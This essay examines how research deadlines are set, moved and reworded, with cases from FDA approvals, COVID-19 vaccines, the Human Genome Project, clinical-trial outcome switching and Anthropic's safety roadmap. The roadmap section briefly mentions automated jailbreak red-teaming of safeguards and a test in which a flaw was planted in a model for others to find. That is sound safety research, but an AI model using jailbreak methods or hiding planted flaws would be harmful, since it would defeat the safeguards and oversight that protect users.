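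In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that FDA drug approvals bunched just before the review deadlines, and that the drugs approved then later had more safety problems. They counted a drug as having a safety problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label. The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the agency's own records.

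| | Approved near a deadline | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety problems, as first reported | 14% | 3% |
| After the correction | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected figures, from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, correspond to about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second. With numbers this small, four or five missing warnings were a serious error. The risk is still about three times as high near the deadline, but with so few drugs the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 6.5.

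Haste is only one possible explanation for why drugs approved just before a deadline have more problems. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, while a doubtful one can take them until the deadline, so the last drugs approved before it would have more problems even if nobody had rushed. Approvals just after the deadline are a better comparison than approvals at all other times, because those drugs were presumably about as hard to judge.

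Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions clustered before the deadlines, and again linked tight timing to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli is the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so neither side is neutral. The clustering is better established than any harm to patients, which is still an open question. A higher risk might also be worth accepting if patients get good drugs sooner.

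The FDA's deadlines could change when decisions were made because a reviewer can always decide on an application, though the decision may be wrong. A researcher can't solve a problem by deciding to. The nearest equivalent is to declare success with a weaker result.

### COVID-19 vaccines

On 15 May 2020 President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, manufacture and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The health department said it aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021. Meeting that deadline required solving a research problem, because nobody had licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years.

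The target combined a research goal with a production goal, which had different outcomes. In the autumn, officials added a smaller target for December.

| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A safe and effective vaccine by January 2021 | Met: the FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's on 18 December |
| 300 million doses by January 2021 | Missed: companies had released about 64 million by the end of the month |
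| 20 million people vaccinated in December 2020 | Missed: about 3 million had received a first dose |

The programme did not meet its full goal as originally worded. The health department later reworded the goal so that only the first doses were due by January, and the programme met that version. The government had distributed 300 million doses by late April. That took about a third longer than planned, close to the average overrun for American weapons programmes.

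The scientists were on time but the factories were late, even though production ought to respond more to money and effort. The 300 million doses were supposed to come from several vaccines, but of the six candidates the programme backed, all with the same target, only two were ready by January. Johnson & Johnson's followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The FDA never authorised the other two, from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi and GSK. With a single candidate, the government would probably have missed both goals. Like DARPA's desert challenge, the programme owed much of its success to the number of attempts.

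Money saved time mainly by letting companies run steps in parallel that they normally run in sequence. A company usually waits for trial results before it sets up production, because most candidates fail. If a trial and a production line each take eight months, doing them together saves eight months but wastes the production line if the vaccine doesn't work. The government took over much of that risk, and the programme's budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion. Money also paid for very large trials. A vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants fall ill, and doubling the number of participants roughly halves the wait.

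Earlier research contributed at least as much. Scientists had spent years learning how to deliver genetic instructions into cells as messenger RNA and how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. Moderna and its government partners settled on a design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, two months before Trump announced the deadline. Some of the work on the spike protein came from the research centre that President Clinton had announced in 1997, which missed its 2007 deadline for finding an AIDS vaccine.

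The effect of the date itself is much harder to see. Pfizer finished first, and it took no American government money for development, only a $1.95 billion order for doses if the vaccine worked. By the end of December, Britain had authorised the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca, and China had approved one from Sinopharm. Teams in several countries finished at about the same time, which suggests that the pandemic drove them more than an American target did. The date probably helped most with coordination, since the army, the manufacturers and the suppliers of vials all had to prepare for the same winter.

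There was also pressure to finish too early. Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. In September nine companies pledged not to seek approval until large trials had shown their vaccines worked and were safe. The FDA then asked for at least two months of follow-up on half the participants, which in practice ruled out authorisation before the election. A research organisation that announces a deadline could protect itself from such pressure in the same way, by setting the checks a result must pass and giving someone else the power to enforce them.

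### Problems limited by effort and problems limited by ideas

Governments set dates for both a COVID-19 vaccine and an AIDS vaccine, and spent heavily on both. Progress on the COVID-19 vaccine was limited mostly by effort, because by May 2020 researchers had several plausible designs and needed to make and test them. They still lack a design that works for HIV, so progress there depends mostly on finding a new idea.

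A deadline that brings in more effort can in principle help both when the remaining work is known and when the problem still needs a new idea, but it improves the chance of finishing on time by very different amounts. Suppose a laboratory has six years of known work left and promises to finish in four. If the promise brings in enough support to double its staff, and the work divides evenly among them, it finishes in three years. Now suppose a second laboratory makes the same promise but needs a new idea, which it has a 2% chance of finding each year. Doubling the staff might at best double that rate to 4%, which raises the chance of success within four years from 8% to 15%. The extra staff halve the expected wait in both cases, from six years to three and from 50 years to 25, but the second laboratory will probably still miss its deadline.

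Even these figures overstate how well the second laboratory would do, because doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the number of good ideas. A deadline may also push researchers towards whichever approach looks quickest, when a problem without a known solution benefits from a variety of approaches.

A useful test is to ask what a laboratory would do with twice as many people. A deadline and a budget may well bring the solution sooner if the laboratory can list tasks for the extra people, but the deadline is unlikely to do much if it can only say that they would look for new approaches.

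AI has started to make this distinction less clear in mathematics, because a laboratory can now pay for many attempts at finding an idea. A deadline may then bring the solution sooner if it frees up computing power and the model is capable of solving the problem.

Planners also sometimes misjudge what is limiting a project. The physicists at the National Ignition Facility thought they were limited by effort, but they did not understand their own capsules, and the 2012 deadline did not help them do so.

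## How dates are moved and goals reworded

Most of the famous research deadlines that failed were announced in a speech, had no regular progress reports, and passed without being revised. Organisations that publish updates on their goals can change the date or the goal before anyone scores it. There are seven common ways to do this.

| Move | Example | Did those responsible explain it? |
|---|---|---|
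| Shifting the date | The X Prize Foundation moved the last date for its Moon prize from 2014 to 2018 | Yes |
| Narrowing the scope | Japan's Fifth Generation officials turned from machines that converse to parallel computing | Partly |
| Replacing the test | Leaders of the Human Genome Project promised a "complete" sequence, then listed the goal as 95% of the part that contains genes | Not when they declared success |
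| Renaming the goal | Anthropic now calls "provable inference" "inference verification" | Yes |
| Declaring partial success | President Clinton announced a "first survey" of the human genome in 2000 | Yes |
| Retiring the goal | Anthropic withdrew its goal of upholding Claude's Constitution | Yes |
| Falling silent | The National Cancer Institute stopped mentioning its 2015 goal | No |

A revision is open if whoever makes it states the old wording, the new wording, the date of the change and the reason. It is quiet if a reader has to find an old copy to notice it.

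A delay is scored the same whether or not it is explained, but an explanation helps a forecaster judge the new date. Suppose two laboratories each postpone a result by a year. One explains that it moved half its staff to urgent work, and the other that its method stopped working on larger problems. The first laboratory's new date may be sound, since the remaining work is the same as before. The second needs a new method, so its new date is no more trustworthy than the old one. If both had changed the date without explanation, outsiders couldn't have distinguished the two cases.

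It also matters when a goal is reworded. A team that rewrites its test in the first year, before it has any results, can't be choosing a test it already passes. OpenAI, for example, changed the wording of its March 2028 goal with more than a year left.

### The Human Genome Project

In 1990 the United States began trying to read the three billion letters of human DNA. The National Institutes of Health and the U.S. Department of Energy planned to spend about $200 million a year for about 15 years (*Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance*, 1990), and Congress expected the work to finish by the end of 2005.

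By October 1998, eight years into the Human Genome Project, laboratories around the world had finished about 6% of the sequence. A forecast based on that rate would have put completion another 125 years away, but the project's leaders moved the deadline two years earlier, to the end of 2003 (Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, 1998, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*).

They could do so because the early years had gone mostly into maps and machinery. The goals of the first five-year plan were to sequence only 10 million letters of human DNA, a third of one percent of the total, make genetic maps, and develop a way to sequence DNA for 50 cents a letter. By 1998 laboratories had the maps and could sequence DNA for roughly that price. When a team spends its first years building tools, the share of the final product it has finished is a poor measure of progress.

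In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a rival company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once and have computers fit the fragments together, while the public laboratories mapped long pieces of DNA and then read them one at a time. BioCentury, in *Genomic one-upsmanship* (1998), noted that the public project's new date followed an 18-month review, but interpreted its timing as a response to Celera. Collins and colleagues attributed the new date to better technology and experience, and noted that 2003 would be the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix.

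Competition probably sped up the work, though nobody can say by how much. According to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, the public laboratories had sequenced less than 15% of the genome in 11 years when Celera's challenge led to a large increase in their resources. But sequencing was also getting much cheaper. By November 2002 the laboratories could finish more than 1.4 billion letters a year at under nine cents each, while the 1998 plan had set a goal of 500 million at 25 cents.

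The race also produced an interim goal. The 1998 plan included a rougher "working draft" of at least 90% of the genome by the end of 2001, and in March 1999 the leaders moved that date up to the spring of 2000. On 26 June 2000 President Clinton appeared with Venter and Francis Collins, who led the public project, and congratulated both teams on what the White House's *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000) calls "an initial sequencing". Emmett explains in *The Human Genome* that the "survey" meant two separate products, the public project's "working draft" and Celera's "first assembly". The shared label let both teams announce a finish on the same day.

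The draft was eighteen months early under the 1998 plan but a few days late under the later one, which called for it by spring 2000. Its coverage is harder to judge. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reported that the draft covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome, with about 150,000 gaps. That part makes up about 92% of the genome, so the draft covered roughly 83% of the whole, less than the 90% in the 1998 plan. The laboratories still had a year and a half under that plan to make up the difference.

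On 14 April 2003 the National Human Genome Research Institute declared the Human Genome Project complete, with all its goals achieved more than two years ahead of schedule. The project was that far ahead of the 2005 deadline, but only about eight months ahead of the 2003 deadline set in 1998. The institute listed the sequencing goal as 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome and reported that the laboratories had finished 99% of it. The 1998 goal had no percentage and read "Complete human sequence by end of 2003". The later goal is easier, and it makes the result appear to exceed what was promised.

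*Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence* (Cole, McCann and colleagues, 2008) reports that the finished version of the human genome had 341 gaps. Of these, 308 were in the gene-rich part and covered about 28 million DNA letters in total. The other 33 contained most of the missing DNA, chiefly highly repetitive stretches at the middles and ends of chromosomes, so the number of gaps was a poor measure of how much was missing.

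In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, an international group of geneticists, published *The complete sequence of a human genome*. The sequence has 3.055 billion letters, with no gaps on any chromosome except Y. It added nearly 200 million letters, including 99 predicted protein-coding genes. The consortium published the Y chromosome a year later.

The 2003 deadline should still be scored "met as stated", though only just. Collins and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the aim was a sequence without gaps, but that researchers must record the size and position of any gaps they couldn't close. Readers therefore knew that some gaps might remain, and no method available in 2003 could reliably read the repetitive regions. A judge who holds the project to the word "complete" would instead choose "met as reworded" and say that the original goal took more than 18 years longer. The 2003 sequence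 gave geneticists nearly everything the planners had promised for finding disease genes, but very little for studying the middles of chromosomes.

### The Google Lunar X Prize

The X Prize Foundation, an American charity that runs technology competitions, moved the deadline for its Moon prize without changing the test. In September 2007 it offered $20 million of Google's money to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition pictures. The top prize would fall to $15 million after 2012 and lapse at the end of 2014.

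The foundation later moved the last date to the end of 2015, then the end of 2016, then the end of 2017, and finally 31 March 2018. In January 2018 it conceded that no team would launch in time, and the prize lapsed.

Governments had been landing machines on the Moon since 1966, so a landing was clearly possible. The teams' main difficulty was paying for the spacecraft and the launch. Even so, a forecaster had good reason to doubt each new date. By August 2017 four in a row had failed, and Laplace's rule would have given the fifth a 1 in 6 chance.

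The outcome of the Google Lunar XPRIZE is easy to score because the foundation never weakened what a team had to do on the Moon. It moved the deadline four times, and nobody won. Another extension might not have helped the best-known entrant, SpaceIL of Israel, whose lander crashed on the Moon in April 2019.

### Why sponsors keep granting extensions

Repeated extensions look like weakness, but a sensible sponsor can have good reasons for them. Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, model a project that needs a fixed stretch of uninterrupted work. Setbacks strike at random, and each one wipes out all progress so far. If the work needs a time X and setbacks come at an average rate λ, then:

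Expected time to finish = (exp(λX) − 1) / λ

A job that needs 12 months in a row without a setback takes about 21 months if setbacks average one a year, and about 38 months if they average two.

A setback returns the project to its starting point. If it was worth starting, it is worth starting again, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the expected cost of finishing is the same as on the first day. A sponsor who could watch the work would therefore keep paying until it was done, however many setbacks occurred.

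The sponsor can't watch the contractor work, so the contractor can pocket the money, invent a setback and ask for more time. If the sponsor always agrees, the contractor never has to do any work. A rigid deadline doesn't solve this either. A contractor who suffers a real setback three months into a 12-month job, and can no longer finish on time, does best to keep quiet and pocket the remaining nine months of funding.

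Feng and colleagues find that the sponsor's best contract combines a bonus for early delivery with a soft deadline. If the contractor reports a setback when too little time remains to finish, the sponsor decides at random whether to extend the deadline or cancel the project. The chance of an extension is the time remaining divided by the time the job needs. For a 12-month job, the chance of getting a fresh 12 months is 75% with nine months left and 25% with three months left. A contractor who wastes time before admitting a setback reduces their chance of an extension, so they have no reason to delay.

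Under this contract, many projects run late or are cancelled even when everyone behaves well. If the sponsor allows 12 months at the start and setbacks average one a year, the contractor finishes on time in 37% of cases and after one or more extensions in 21%. The sponsor cancels the other 42%, although all of those projects were still worth finishing.

Sponsors rarely draw lots, and in the model they would struggle to, because once a setback has happened, a sponsor who expects the contractor to keep working gains more by extending the project than by cancelling it. The threat to cancel is therefore hard to believe unless something binds the sponsor to carry it out. Feng and colleagues show that a sponsor who can't commit to cancelling should allow more time at the outset, which makes it less likely that they will have to choose between extending and cancelling.

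The lunar prize fits this account fairly well. The teams paid for most of their own work and Google would pay the main prize only for a landing, so another year cost the sponsor little. In May 2015 the foundation said that the extension to 2017 would stand only if at least one team produced a launch contract by the end of 2015, and SpaceIL produced one that October. This condition was better than a lottery because a launch contract is hard to fake, whereas the sponsor in the model sees nothing they can verify until the finished project arrives.

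The argument for extensions is weaker in open research. Feng and colleagues assume that everyone knows the project can succeed, so a setback delays the project but is not evidence that it is impossible. Suppose a sponsor starts with a 50% chance that a method can work at all. Each one-year attempt has a 63% chance of failing if the method can work, and is certain to fail if it can't. The chance that the method can work falls to 39% after one failure and 20% after three, so the sponsor would be wrong to fund a fourth attempt on the grounds that nothing has changed.

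### How often researchers quietly change their goals

Quiet rewording can be measured well in clinical trials, because researchers are supposed to register what they will measure before they begin. Each measurement, such as survival after a year, is called an outcome, and the primary outcome is the main test of the treatment. If researchers choose their outcomes after seeing the data, even a useless treatment can look successful. It has a 23% chance of a statistically significant result on at least one of five independent outcomes.

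Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began.

| Comparison | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 | 76% |
| Secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 | 55% |
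| Added outcomes declared as additions | about 58 of 423 | 14% |
| Trials with at least one discrepancy | 58 of 67 | 87% |

All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change their outcomes if they say so and explain why. Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct reporting, so the discrepancies they found were undeclared. Primary outcomes are the closest match to a publicly announced goal. Of the 23 primary outcomes that researchers didn't report correctly, 19 were missing from the article and four appeared as secondary outcomes.

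The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials with discrepancies. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 it received, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one trial.

Editors at *Annals* replied that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", since the first plan may be wrong. That is a fair defence of changing an outcome, but not of failing to mention the change. Editors at *The New England Journal of Medicine* said that the journal had never required authors to follow CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration. That comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at both *The New England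 Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every registered outcome, yet the 67 articles contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new ones.

Many of the changes were probably harmless, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't try to judge which ones mattered. They cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that examined the effect on results, switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

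These researchers had registries, laws and editors to hold them to what they had promised. A company that announces a research goal usually has none of these, so quiet rewording may be at least as common among companies. But more people remember a headline goal than a trial's minor secondary outcome, so they may be more likely to notice when it changes.

### Anthropic's safety roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which dates from February 2026, lists goals with target dates for security, preventing misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the goals with the company's reasons, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the earlier versions, so an outsider can score each goal against its original wording.

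| Goal | First date | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic started two and logged this on 2 April | Met as stated |
| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | Met as stated |
| Plan a highly isolated research environment, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, then judged the project "broadly achieved" | Re-timed |
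| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Published in June | Met as stated |
| Build a prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | Anthropic built a prototype and renamed the goal | Met as reworded |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | Dropped |
| Match outside hackers at breaking safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October | Reached early |
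| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | | Not yet due |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | | Not yet due |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | | Not yet due |

Anthropic added two more policy goals in October, due on 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027.

Six of the goals have come due. Anthropic met three as stated, all of which required a decision or a document. The other three needed more technical work, and the company met none of them cleanly by the original date. Breaking its own safeguards was also a technical goal, but it doesn't count until it comes due in January.

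Phase 1 of the security project was an inventory of what a research environment under extreme security would need, with a first analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May Anthropic extended the deadline by four and a half months, explaining that it had moved the resources to broader security improvements that would do more good. The extension lengthened the plan from 43 days to 181, a factor of 4.2, but the company attributed it to a change in priorities rather than unexpected difficulty. If so, the ratio is little evidence of how badly the company estimates technical work. Outsiders can't check the explanation directly, though they can see whether the broader improvements arrive by July 2027.

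On 19 October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project, and the archive lists it as completed on 30 September. The company had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure the loss in productivity. It hadn't focused on physical security controls, which the project's description included. Phase 1 alone didn't require those controls, so Anthropic probably met its second date. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon.

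The goal of "provable inference" was to sign a model's outputs in a way that proves which weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) produced them. That would expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model. Anthropic built a prototype that checks this on its production systems and said it had fully achieved the goal. It renamed the goal "inference verification", explaining that the original aim was high assurance and that a proof is only one way to get it. That reason is sensible, but Anthropic announced the new name nearly three weeks after the due date, and high assurance is a weaker standard than proof. To decide whether the difference matters, an outsider would need to know how often a tampered output would pass the check.

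The contest with outside hackers is the best result in the log. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It called this a research problem and said it had only "moderate confidence" of success. Its automated system was then tested on eight questions against each of three generations of safeguards. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, doing in a day or two what took the humans weeks or months. The 24 results are not independent, because the same eight questions were used three times. The comparison also covered only biological weapons, but the goal included chemical weapons, so a strict judge would want a similar test for chemical weapons before recording a full success in January.

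Anthropic's goal for Claude's Constitution, the document in which it describes how Claude should behave, was to keep the public text up to date and check training data against it, test Claude's behaviour partly by looking inside the model, and thoroughly attack its own arguments that the model was safe. Anthropic at first promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, it made what it called a clarification: the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the changed text, which may be much later.

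Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after it came due. It reported that it had done most of the work, but had attacked its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running the check on training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A useless check would also have found nothing, so Anthropic could test whether this one works by planting bad examples in the data and seeing whether it catches them. The company says it is still thinking about which goals work best for alignment, and for now the roadmap's alignment section has no dated goal.

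The log is unusually open, but Anthropic writes the goals, edits them and decides whether it has met them. It shares some details only with its full-time staff, its board and the trust that elects most of the board. The company says it will try not to revise goals "in a less ambitious direction because we simply can't execute", but only it knows whether that was the reason for a given change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy behind the roadmap "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

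Some of the goals are also very hard to fail. One is for Anthropic to publish, by 15 January, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Other goals have become harder. In October the company added two areas to its broad security goal, which is to achieve "a strong majority" of the items listed. In July 2027 outsiders should score the February list as well as the longer one, because success on the new items could otherwise offset failures on the old ones.

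### Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is the company's most ambitious dated goal for safety research, but it isn't on the roadmap. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works. Researchers can see every number in a model but mostly can't tell what the numbers represent.

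In the same essay, Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much as MRI scans help diagnose patients. This forecast and the goal describe nearly the same achievement, but the goal was due at least two years before the date he was confident about, so it looks like a stretch goal.

Researchers had made real progress by then. Anthropic's team had found more than 30 million features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. In one exercise, a team planted a behavioural flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Finding one planted flaw is encouraging, but it falls far short of reliably finding most of the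 problems in a model that nobody has tampered with.

By October 2026 Anthropic described interpretability as an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment, and said that all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include evidence from it. This shows that the company uses the methods regularly, but not what share of problems they catch. Anthropic's Constitution goal had been for interpretability to add "meaningful signal" beyond what behavioural tests reveal, and the company had only moderate confidence of achieving this. That goal is much less ambitious than detecting most problems.

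Anthropic's 2027 interpretability goal has no resolution criterion, and "reliably", "most" and "problems" are all open to interpretation. In one possible test, outsiders would plant a different fault in each of 50 copies of a current model and mix these with 50 untouched copies. Investigators using only interpretability tools would have to identify more than half of the faults while raising few false alarms. The test would miss faults nobody thought to plant, but Anthropic could publish it now, before knowing whether it would pass.

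The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than four weeks away, or before it ends. The goal is not yet due on either reading.

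## How a deadline changes what researchers disclose about progress

Before a deadline, funders and the public can judge a project only by what its team reports. The team knows which experiments have failed and which step is delaying the work. If it has promised a result by a certain date, it has more reason than usual to make its progress look good, or to say nothing about it.

*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. Junior developers often knew about the lies when their managers didn't. The survey counted people who had ever encountered a false report, so it doesn't show what share of reports are false.

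Economists have worked out what people should report, and when, if each side acts in its own interest. The answer depends mainly on who has the information and who sets the reporting rules.

### A sponsor who can't see the first breakthrough

Green and Taylor consider a sponsor who pays a team to solve a problem that needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. In drug development, these might be finding a molecule that works in a test tube and then showing that it works in patients. Only the team sees the first breakthrough, and it can't prove the breakthrough happened, but the second is visible to everyone because it completes the project.

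Breakthroughs arrive at a constant hazard rate while the team works. As in Feng and colleagues' model of deadline extensions, the team can secretly divert the money, which stops progress, and both sides know the problem can be solved.

In an invented example, each of two breakthroughs takes a year of honest work on average, the sponsor pays $10 million a year, and the solution is worth $100 million. Money the team diverts is worth half as much to it, or $5 million a year. The team earns a bonus only if it makes both breakthroughs, and the bonus is bigger if it finishes sooner.

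Suppose a project needs two breakthroughs and the sponsor sets a single final deadline. With six months left, a team that has made the first breakthrough has a 39% chance of finishing, and a team that hasn't has a 9% chance. With one month left, the chances are 8% and 0.3%. For a short time t and a hazard rate λ, the chance of making both breakthroughs is about (λt)²/2, so halving the time left cuts that chance to about a quarter but only halves the gain from diverting money. A team without the first breakthrough will therefore give up before the deadline and divert whatever funding is left.

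The sponsor would like to cut off such teams but can't tell which they are. If it cancelled every project that had no breakthrough by a certain date, every team would claim to have one. It could pay unsuccessful teams to own up, which would produce honest answers but no more research. Green and Taylor's best contract keeps these teams working:

1. The sponsor guarantees funding up to a soft deadline, which is about 35 months away in the example. Nobody has to report anything before then.
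2. At the soft deadline, the sponsor asks whether the team has made the first breakthrough. If the team says yes, it gets a short hard deadline, about 16 months later, and the sponsor cancels the project if it isn't finished by then.
3. If the team says no, it goes on probation. The sponsor cancels the project at random, with about a 6% chance each month. A team that reports its breakthrough during probation gets 16 months from that day.

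The contract works only if lying about progress pays a team no more than telling the truth. A team that lies at the soft deadline gets 16 months of funding it can divert, which is worth about $6.6 million to the team. An honest team on probation must therefore expect to gain at least that much.

The sponsor arranges this through the cancellation rate. The bonus is just large enough to make honest work as attractive as diverting money, so each year of probation is worth $5 million to the team. If the hard deadline is D years long, the sponsor cancels at a rate of 1/D, and a team that made no breakthrough would last D years on average. Staying on probation and lying about a breakthrough are then both worth $5 million × D. The sponsor would like to give a team with a real breakthrough more than 16 months, but a longer hard deadline would make lying profitable.

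A team that has made the breakthrough prefers to disclose it, because it has a 73% chance of finishing within 16 months and no reason to risk cancellation by staying silent.

In the example, 79% of teams finish before the soft deadline and never have to report. Most of the rest report a first breakthrough. About one team in twenty has nothing to report, and 42% of those still finish.

Green and Taylor prove that the sponsor expects to make more by asking for reports than it would if even the team couldn't tell whether it had made the first breakthrough. The gain can be small. With these numbers, the sponsor expects to make $52.4 million with reports and $52.2 million if nobody can see the first breakthrough. Reports matter more when a project is barely worth funding. If the solution were worth $40 million, the sponsor could expect to make about $0.8 million with reports and wouldn't fund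 the project without them.

Paperwork also discourages false claims of progress. If filing a claim takes the team time and effort worth $500,000, the gain from lying falls by about five weeks' worth of diverted funding. Honest teams often avoid this burden because they finish before anyone asks for a report.

Some funders are vague about what happens to late projects, which has a similar effect to cancelling at random. Green and Taylor quote the National Institutes of Health, which warns grant holders that they "risk losing funding" if a report is extremely late, and the National Science Foundation, which reserves the right to withhold payments.

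The model fits staged grants and development contracts, where the sponsor can stop paying and the team knows the method will work eventually. It fits open problems less well because Green and Taylor, like Feng and colleagues, assume the approach can work.

### A team that sets its own interim deadline

Teams that many investors want to fund can often choose what to report. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a startup with a two-stage project and an investor who pays as the work proceeds and can stop at any time. The investor benefits from the result only if the startup finishes by a fixed final deadline. The startup wants the payments to last as long as possible.

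At the start, neither side knows how the work will go. Later, only the startup sees which stages it has finished. Before the first payment, the startup commits to a policy for reporting its progress, and the model assumes that it follows this policy.

If the project looks promising, the startup commits only to announcing that it has finished, and it delays even that announcement because the investor will stop paying on hearing it. If the project looks less promising, the investor wants more, so the startup promises to announce completion immediately and to admit at an interim deadline if it hasn't completed the first stage.

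Suppose each stage takes a year on average, the work costs $10 million a year, and the final deadline is three years away. If the result is worth $25 million, an investor who will hear promptly about completion, but about nothing else, gains about $2.5 million on average. The startup can take that gain for itself by delaying the news. If the result is worth $21.5 million, the same investor would lose about $0.3 million on average, so they won't invest.

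An interim deadline makes the second project fundable. The investor would prefer a deadline after about a year, which would give it an expected gain of $0.4 million. But the startup chooses the date, and it picks the latest one the investor will accept, after about 2.4 years, which lets the investor just break even.

This result depends on the final deadline. If the hazard rate is constant and there is no deadline, a startup that hasn't finished its first stage has the same prospects as on its first day. But with seven months left, it needs two breakthroughs in a period that usually isn't long enough for one, so the investor would be right to stop funding it.

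When a laboratory volunteers an interim milestone, a forecaster might suspect that its backers had doubts, and should check how much time would be left before the deadline if the laboratory missed the milestone. A first progress report due four-fifths of the way to the deadline comes too late to save most of the backers' money.

### A sponsor who knows the task is hard

*Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) models a sponsor who knows how much effort a task needs and a worker who doesn't. The sponsor first discloses enough to make the worker optimistic that the task is easy. If the task is hard, the sponsor admits this only once the worker has done enough to make finishing worthwhile.

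Suppose an easy task takes two years, a hard one takes four, and the reward is worth three years of work. Nobody would knowingly start the hard task. A worker who thinks there is a 60% chance that the task is easy will start, because they have a 60% chance of gaining the equivalent of a year's work and a 40% chance of losing it. After a year, a hard task has three years left, and the reward just covers them. If the sponsor reveals only then that the task is hard, the worker carries on, though they would have refused if they had known at the outset.

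If the worker initially sees only a 40% chance that the task is easy, the sponsor has to disclose some information before the worker will start. It can commit to warning the worker immediately in a third of the cases where the task is hard. A worker who gets no warning then puts the chance of an easy task at 50%, which is just high enough for them to start.

A government that pays for a large facility in yearly instalments can be in the worker's position. If the laboratory knew from the start that the work would take twice as long as announced, it does best to say so once the remaining cost has fallen below the value of the finished facility. This assumes the laboratory knew, and the planning fallacy often explains a late admission better.

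| Who has the information | What they know | Who sets the reporting rules | When bad news comes out | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team | Whether it has made the first breakthrough | The sponsor | At the soft deadline | A staged research grant |
| The team | Which stages it has finished | The team | As late as the investor will accept | A startup in demand with investors |
| The sponsor | How hard the task is | The sponsor | Once the worker is close enough to continue | Leaders recruiting partners for a long project |

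A company that announces a deadline for research it funds itself is most like Senkov's startup, because it chooses what to report. But the startup must follow its reporting policy, while the company can usually publish its good results and leave out the bad ones.

### What outsiders can learn from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why silence can be a sign of poor progress. Suppose ten laboratories have progress scores from 1 to 10, one at each score, and each can prove its score at no cost. If outsiders assume that a silent laboratory has the average score of 5.5, the laboratories with 6 or more will publish. The silent ones then average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish as well. The laboratory with 3 publishes next, then the one with 2, which leaves only the lowest-scoring laboratory silent.

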